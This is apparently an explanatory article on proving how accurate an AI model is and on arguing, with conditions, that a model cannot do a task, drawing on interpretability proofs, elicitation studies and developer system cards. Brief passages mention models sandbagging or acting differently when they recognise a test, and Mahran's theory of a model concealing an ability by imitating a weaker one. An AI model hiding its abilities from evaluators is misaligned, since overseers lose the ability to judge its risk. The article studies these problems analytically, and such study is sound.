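Even shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by splitting the calculation into parts and assuming the worst for each part separately. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a model is right whenever the sum of two quantities is positive. In case A, the first quantity is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. In case B, the first is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. The sum is always at least 9, but the separate minimums, 0 and −1, add up to only −1, so they don't prove that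 the model is right. A prover who knows that the second quantity depends mostly on the case can move its average in each case into the first quantity. The first quantity is then 10 in both cases and what remains of the second is at least −1, which proves that the sum is at least 9.

The team tried 102 proof strategies on every model. The table gives approximate costs and average bounds for some of them.

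| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst part by part, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify two of the matrices, with careful limits on the errors | 2 million | 61.0% |
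| The same simplifications with crude limits on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Checking only the lists with at most three different numbers cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Each further cut in computation lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. The crudest bound guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the models are right on nearly all of them.

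For each strategy, the team proved that the calculated bound can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever its weights. A mistaken explanation of how the model works therefore weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method also tests explanations, since a faithful and simple explanation should lead to a short proof of a tight bound. Among models with equally long proofs, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for those whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

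### Why errors accumulate in larger models

The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices. When the team replaced each matrix with a simplified version, the combined error was small. But nobody could briefly explain why the separate errors didn't reinforce one another, so the team had to assume in the proof that they did reinforce one another. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound useless.

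More layers make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers with a single list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error of this description at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $e_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers would be 10.2, about a thousand times the error of one layer.

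The crosscoder study used a story-writing model with 33 million weights. Its bound for the whole model ruled nothing out, although its bound within a single layer did rule something out. Part of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron, the unit that applies a nonlinear function, because a short proof can't consider all their combinations. The team therefore trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. In the middle of the network, that feature alone then preserved 63% of what the full description captured, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This is progress towards shorter proofs, but it hasn't yet produced a useful bound on what the model can do.

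Other extensions have used only small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained bounds for many networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rearrangements of five cups. Many of the networks without a bound turned out not to work as the proposed explanation described. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a type of layer that the largest-number models lacked, and aimed for bounds that require computation growing only in proportion to the number of weights.

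Researchers can prove statements about larger models if they restrict the inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) considers every version of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms. For one layer at a time, it proves a limit on how far an interpretable stand-in for that layer can differ from the original. On GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, the stand-ins became much less faithful in later layers. Special training cut the proven limit at one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when words were replaced.

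Verification programs can't yet track a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new set at every layer. The bounds for separate layers therefore don't combine into a proof about the model's answers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove related statements about the tokens a model attends to when its input changes within a limited range.

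How large a model researchers can handle thus depends on the claim:

| What the proof covers | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy over a whole task, without running every input | Small networks trained on one task, all well under a million parameters |
| The error of a description within one layer | A story-writing model with 33 million parameters |
| The behaviour of one layer near a given sentence | GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and some other open models |
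| The probability of an acceptable short answer to one prompt | Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, using BEAVER |

If a task has few enough possible inputs, a developer can test a model of any size on all of them. For example, it can run even the largest model on all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and prove its exact accuracy at adding them. The company could do the same for a form that offers staff a few thousand fixed combinations of table, month and region. It can't do this for questions that staff word freely, because there are too many to run.

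### Estimating a network's average output from its weights

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with accumulating errors by no longer assuming the worst case. If each of 100 layers adds an error of 1 in an unknown direction, the total could be 100. If the directions are independent, it will typically be about 10. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that helped to fund their work, is trying to turn this kind of reasoning into estimates that need less computation than sampling. ARC's motive, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025), is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if that is too rare to appear in any sample. If a catastrophe required three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, about 3 million samples could establish the individual rates. Multiplying them gives a rate of 1 in $10^{18}$, which is far too low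 to measure by sampling directly.

ARC's most developed method is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take a network's weights and assume that its inputs follow independent bell curves. The calculation then goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Describe the inputs by their cumulants. These are numbers that start with the averages and the covariances, and go on to measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.
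2. Calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter the next layer, using the weights.
3. Approximate how the layer's nonlinear function changes the cumulants, keeping only the first few terms of a series.
4. Repeat up to the output, and report its average.

If $x$ and $y$ are independent standard normal inputs, then $0.6x+0.8y$ is also normal, with variance $0.36+0.64=1$. A neuron that computes this sum and replaces negative results with zero therefore has an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. A tester would need about 3,400 random inputs to estimate that average with a standard error of 0.01. In later layers the values are no longer exactly normal, and the terms that the calculation drops cause errors.

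For networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, the team proved that the method can match the accuracy of sampling while reducing computation by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial nonlinear functions and a demanding accuracy target. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the method was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. When they had eight, the method's most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software doesn't turn all of the savings into shorter running times.

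The advantage is largest for rare events. Using the compute needed to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A plain sample of that size would usually contain no such event. Wu and Hilton's earlier attempt to extrapolate from activations was less successful, but it was tested on small trained transformers, which are a harder case.

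The proof in this work concerns the method's average accuracy over random networks and doesn't bound the error for any particular network. A trained network isn't random, and its weights may have a structure that makes the dropped terms large. Perhaps for this reason, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training when the team used it to train a small network. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC describes such estimates as chains of assumptions that don't necessarily have a rigorous justification.

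*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how wrong such an estimate can be. Suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone checks. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. ARC's kind of estimator uses those 100 outputs but still assumes an average of 0 for the rest. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million possible inputs, so it returns roughly 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, that estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC responds that such a regularity must have an explanation, which the estimator should receive along with the weights.

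Nobody yet knows how to find such explanations for large trained models. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its outputs do. ARC therefore plans to record the structure while training creates it, but concedes in the overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is easy to write for bell curves but hard for the questions people ask a chatbot. In 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve its algorithms, still for random networks. Its returning executive director calls the research plan "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

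### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a programme with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

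The certificate can be an absolute proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

An obvious objection is that if researchers can't prove a useful bound for a whole network with 33 million parameters, they are very far from proving one for a frontier model. Supporters of the programme reply that the verifier can check the model's output instead of the model itself. For the query-writing model, the specification could be "the query changes no data". Database languages have precise rules, so a small program can prove this for each query before it runs, however large the model is. The proof bounds what the system does but doesn't measure the model's capability. If the model's queries were so bad that the checker rejected them all, the system would still meet the specification but do nothing useful.

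Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises the other objection, that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that description may be wrong. One of his examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably never makes a dangerous pathogen. The proof would need a model that predicts what any DNA sequence does in a human body, and nobody has one. A supporter could instead prove a narrower specification, such as "the machine makes only sequences on an approved list", but people would still have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof wouldn't show whether they had chosen well.

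Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect. They propose using world models that include uncertainty estimates, and monitoring that switches the system to a safe fallback when events don't match the model. Monitoring works best when it detects a mismatch before harm occurs. The overall risk estimate must also include the chance that the world model is wrong. If a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the overall chance of harm could be slightly over 1%, and improving the proof would barely change it.

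Even the database rule has gaps of this kind. A query that changes no data can still show someone their colleagues' salaries or keep the server busy for an hour. The company can add a rule for each problem it thinks of and check those rules just as strictly. But it can't write a complete rule for "the query answers the question the user meant", so it still has to estimate the accuracy of the model's answers using sampling and human graders.

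## Claiming that a model cannot do a task

The company has mostly needed lower bounds, because its staff want to know how far they can rely on the model. Some decisions need an upper bound instead. Suppose the finance director requires an analyst to prepare every quarterly report, and asks whether staff could get the query-writing model to produce one without the analyst. In the earlier test all 100 attempts failed, so with 95% confidence the chance of success is below 3% per attempt. That result alone doesn't justify telling the director that the model can't do it.

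A single correct report would disprove the claim that a model cannot do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat a completed task as conclusive evidence that a model can do at least that much. This requires that the grader is right and that the model did not copy the report. A failure proves only that this attempt failed, since someone else may succeed with a clearer prompt, another tool, more computing time or extra training.

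Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can give lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds, mainly because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. They also note that a model that fails at part of a task may learn the missing part from material in its prompt. Their conclusion applies to tests of behaviour. A proof based on a model's architecture could show that no prompt would make the model succeed, but the known limits no longer hold once the model reasons step by step or uses tools.

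### Sampling error and the elicitation gap

Let $p(c)$ be the model's success rate with set-up $c$, which includes the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and any extra training. The tester tries one set-up $c_0$ and observes a rate $\hat p$. If $C$ contains every set-up that users might try, including $c_0$, the best rate they could reach is

$$\max_{c\in C}p(c)=\hat p+\underbrace{p(c_0)-\hat p}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\max_{c\in C}p(c)-p(c_0)}_{\text{elicitation gap}}$$

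Statistics can bound the sampling error. With 95% confidence, it is at most 3 percentage points after 100 failures and at most 0.03 points after 10,000. More runs don't shrink the elicitation gap. If a tool for saving intermediate tables would raise the success rate from zero to 40%, the gap is still 40 points after 10,000 runs without it. A lower bound doesn't have this problem because the gap is never negative, so any lower bound the tester establishes for $c_0$ also holds for the best set-up.

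Testing more set-ups gives stronger evidence that a model cannot do a task. Suppose the company fixes five set-ups in advance, runs each 300 times and sees no successes. Each set-up's success rate then has a 95% upper bound of 1%. The same bound holds for the best of the five without the Bonferroni correction that a lower bound for the best of 20 prompts needs. The bound is wrong only if the best set-up's true success rate is above 1%, and in that case the chance that all 300 of its runs fail is below 5%. The bound doesn't cover set-ups that nobody tried.

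Models can also underperform in tests, or behave differently when they recognise one, so even the tested set-up may do better in real use.

### Measured effects of prompts, tools and computing time

Researchers can measure the size of the elicitation gap only after someone has found a better set-up. Barnett and Thiergart describe an early example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first scored 5% on one group of security tasks in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google researchers working on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new *scaffold*, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools. With the new scaffold, the model scored 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

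Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made a more controlled comparison with newer models. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question:

- In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting.
- In another, it writes a complete plan before it may use any tools.
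- In the most elaborate one, it takes turns as a planner, an actor and a rater who checks progress.

The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder of two levels, for four of the models. A software defect spoiled some runs with Anthropic's models, mostly in the two scaffolds that start with a plan. The last column excludes those runs.

| Model | Gap, all runs | Gap without spoiled runs |
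|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The 28-point gap is less certain than it looks. Leaving out the spoiled runs would distort the comparison if the defect occurred more often on hard questions. The simplest scaffold also had a web browser while the others had a search tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools. This is a flaw in a study of scaffolds, but it hardly matters for an upper bound, because users can change the tools too. All five models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so even the best scores in the study may be well below what the models can do.

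Better models do not always need less help. In Starace's results at the harder level, Opus, the strongest of the Anthropic models, gained the most from a structured scaffold. Starace had predicted before collecting the data that better models would need less help, which Barnett and Thiergart thought possible but very uncertain. Starace also cites an earlier comparison by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

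Computing time is easier to check than scaffolds, because the tester can see whether the model is running out of it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) plots the score a model would have got under each possible token limit, counting every run that hadn't finished within the limit as a failure. If the curve is still rising at the actual limit, a larger budget would probably help. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens, and quadrupled it when the curve for one scaffold hadn't clearly levelled off. A flat curve suggests that extra tokens wouldn't help with that scaffold, but a different scaffold might make use of them.

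A model can also use much less than the budget a tester allows. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* reports an experiment in which AI agents given larger budgets of labelled examples used more examples in total but a smaller share of the budget. A claim based on "up to 8 million tokens" should therefore include the number of tokens the runs used.

Small losses from several settings can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate this with nine settings, such as tools, reasoning mode and choice of model. If each setting retains 95% of the best achievable performance and the losses multiply, 63% remains, or 39% if each retains 90%. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

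### What fine-tuning brings out

A tester with access to the weights can train the model on the task. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how little training is needed. They trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across task types and model families, including reasoning models.

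If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. A change that small can't hold much of the knowledge a task requires, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the model. This is worrying for anyone claiming that a model can't do a task, because a model that fails a test may be only a tiny adjustment away from passing it. But 50% is the top of the range, and the experiments concern tasks that full fine-tuning improved.

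One way to tell an ability that a model already has from one that training creates may be to measure how much useful information the model absorbs from its training examples. *Bits That Count* measures this in bits, as a quantity called excess description length, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out the theory behind it. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example.

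The company could fine-tune its model on growing numbers of past quarterly reports. If five reports raise the success rate from zero to 40%, the model could already nearly do the task, and a good prompt might well achieve the same rate. If it takes 5,000 reports, staff who can only write prompts are much less likely to achieve it, though someone with that many reports and access to the weights can train the model to do the task. The number of reports needed is good evidence of how close the model was to being able to do the task, but it gives no bound on what a prompt could achieve.

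Testers can't normally check whether their elicitation has worked, because nobody knows the model's true ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building models with a known ability that stays hidden by default. According to the team's online summary, fine-tuning revealed the ability best, examples in the prompt worked reasonably well, and adjusting the model's internal activations was ineffective. Prompting did not work well on open-ended coding tasks, so a tester who only used prompting could have mistaken a hidden ability for a missing one. An ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that has merely never surfaced.

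Barnett and Thiergart object that fine-tuning needs examples of success, which don't exist for a task beyond anyone's ability. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* partly answers this objection with a method that uses no correct answers. It takes the model's own answers from one round as examples for the next, and makes the answers logically consistent with one another. With about 2,000 data points, the method recovered 91–99% of what fine-tuning on correct answers achieved, but with about 30,000 it fell behind. The comparison required tasks with known correct answers, so it is weak evidence about tasks that no person can do.

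### Mahran's partition theory

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no behavioural test can show that a model lacks an ability, however hard the tester tries to elicit it, unless the model cooperates. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

The theory describes a model by how it partitions all possible inputs into groups, where two inputs belong to the same group if the model can't distinguish them. The theory's one axiom is that the model's reply depends on the input only through its group. In symbols, a perception map $P$ assigns an input $s$ to a group and a reply rule $E$ maps the group to a reply, so the model's behaviour is $\beta(s)=E(P(s))$.

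1. Suppose a model can't tell "orders placed in May" from "orders shipped in May". It must write the same query for both questions, and at least one will be wrong. A tester who asks both questions will see a failure, and the model can't avoid it.
2. Now take a model $B$ that draws every distinction a weaker model $C$ draws, and some others besides. Each of $B$'s groups lies inside one of $C$'s groups, so there is a function $h$ that converts one into the other: $P_C(s)=h(P_B(s))$.
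3. $B$ can apply $C$'s reply rule after this conversion. Its reply is then $E_C(h(P_B(s)))=E_C(P_C(s))$, exactly what $C$ would have replied, for every input.
4. A tester who sees only replies can't tell $B$ from $C$, no matter how many questions they ask or how they choose them.

Success therefore shows that a model draws a distinction, but failure doesn't show that the model lacks it unless the model succeeds whenever it can. Mahran calls such a model cooperative. He concludes that anyone who infers inability from behaviour alone in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, must assume that the model is cooperative.

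The last step hardly needs a theory, since anyone who sees only the replies can't distinguish two models whose replies are identical. Mahran's more distinctive point is that what a test can establish depends on which distinctions the tester makes. If the analyst checks only the results of each query, a pass can't show that the model correctly uses a filter that makes no difference to today's data. Harder questions won't help if the analyst grades them the same way, but reading the text of the query would. A second check adds information only if it separates cases that the existing checks treat alike, so two graders that miss the same errors are no better than one. Finer grading raises the lower bound but doesn't create an upper bound.

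Mahran simplifies by assuming that a model either always or never tells two questions apart, that it has no memory between questions, and that any randomness counts as part of the input. A real model may tell two questions apart only some of the time, and Mahran leaves open how far the results extend to that case. He also lets $B$ use any reply rule, without asking whether a trained model could compute it. The theory therefore shows that such imitation is possible but does not show that any model does it.

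A model may also be able to distinguish questions without being able to answer them. A program that copies its input distinguishes every question from every other, yet it can't write a single query. A model that can't tell two questions apart will certainly get one wrong, but it may still get both wrong even if it can tell them apart. Mahran states this limit himself.

The exact imitation in the proof would also do no harm. If $B$ replies as $C$ would to every input, it does so for the company's staff too, so nobody gets a quarterly report from it. The danger comes from a model that matches $C$ in the test but not in use, or from someone who changes the model. Fine-tuning produces a different model, as Mahran points out, so it can reveal an ability that no question to the original would reveal. A company that can't show its model lacks an ability may therefore still be able to defend a narrower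 claim about what particular people will get from the model under stated conditions.

### An upper bound with its conditions

Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this narrower claim. When the risk is that people will misuse a model, only the abilities people can elicit matter, so testers need to be better at elicitation than the people they are worried about. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as a comparison of labour and skills. A professional team can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a government, and once the weights leak, outsiders can do nearly anything the testers did. The comparison fails for a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no person had managed to elicit.

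The tester should use a version of the model that attempts every request. A refusal counts as a failure in the results but doesn't show that the model cannot do the task, and users may find a way around the refusal. Redwood Research distinguishes between prompting such a "helpful-only" model and fine-tuning a separate model for each dangerous task. A developer can reuse the helpful-only model to test many capabilities. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it gives testers an advantage over users who can only write prompts.

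The company can use statistics to bound part of the elicitation gap by sampling people as well as runs. It could choose 59 staff at random, give each one eight hours alone with the model, and ask each for a report. If none succeeds, then with 95% confidence fewer than 5% of all staff would succeed under the same conditions. The bound covers any prompts and tricks the staff would think of, including ones the company's engineers never considered. It no longer applies once someone shares a working prompt with colleagues.

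A safety margin covers what testers missed, and one way to choose it is to look at how much a better set-up has helped in the past. The odds of success rose about 3.3-fold in the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues and about 47-fold in the CyberSecEval case. These factors would raise an upper bound of 1% to about 3% and 32%, respectively. If the director could accept a success rate of 10% after a 47-fold rise in the odds, the company would need about 1,270 failures in a row with each set-up. The margin remains a judgement, because neither factor comes from quarterly reports and a future improvement could be larger.

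With five set-ups and 300 runs of each, the company could write:

> We are 95% confident that this version of the model completes a quarterly report in fewer than 1% of attempts with any of the five set-ups listed, which include fine-tuning on 500 past reports. Each attempt could use up to 8 million tokens, and the median attempt used 3 million. Two engineers spent six weeks looking for better set-ups. Staff can't fine-tune the model and have less time. Even if staff find a set-up that multiplies the odds of success by up to 47, the success rate will stay below a third. We will repeat the test in six months, or sooner if the model gets new tools.

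The 95% applies only to the first sentence. The rest gives evidence that readers can weigh and describes what would make the claim out of date. The rate is per attempt, so the chance of at least one success in many attempts is far higher.

### How developers word their findings

In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that AI companies had implicitly relied on low test scores to justify releasing their models. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that such "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

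By 2026, some developers had stopped claiming that their strongest models could not do certain tasks. OpenAI said in August that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the company's first model at that level. By "cannot rule out", OpenAI meant that it lacked the evidence to set an upper bound on the model's ability below that level, not that the model had the ability. Treating a model as dangerous until such evidence exists is sensible, because a failed test is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a successful one, though this will sometimes restrict a model that couldn't have done the task.

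*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a lower bound expressed in words, and observed successes can establish it. The system card also reports Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. That is an upper bound, and the evidence for it is necessarily weaker because it depends on what the model failed to do in tests and on Anthropic's judgement that the testers had tried hard enough.

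Companies base such findings mainly on benchmarks, experts who probe the model by hand, and studies that compare people working with and without AI, as Transformer describes. These all test behaviour, so a verdict such as "not crossed" is an expert judgement informed by tests, not a confidence bound. To turn it into a conditional bound, a developer would have to state a success rate, the elicitation used to obtain it, and a margin. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results reveal much outside the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

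In some earlier statements, companies didn't even say which version of the model they had tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) criticise Meta in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* for reporting only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B in one area of risk. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but didn't say how often those versions still refused. OpenAI did better in its report on its o1 model, giving separate results before and after safeguards.

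Academic papers often make broader claims on less information. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full give the date of the test, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. A reader who sees "AI fails at this task" in such a paper usually can't tell which set-up failed.

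Once a developer can no longer argue that a model cannot do something, it has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model or its users from doing it. The company can likewise set its accounting system to accept a quarterly report only with an analyst's signature. The finance director's rule would then no longer depend on whether the model can write the report.
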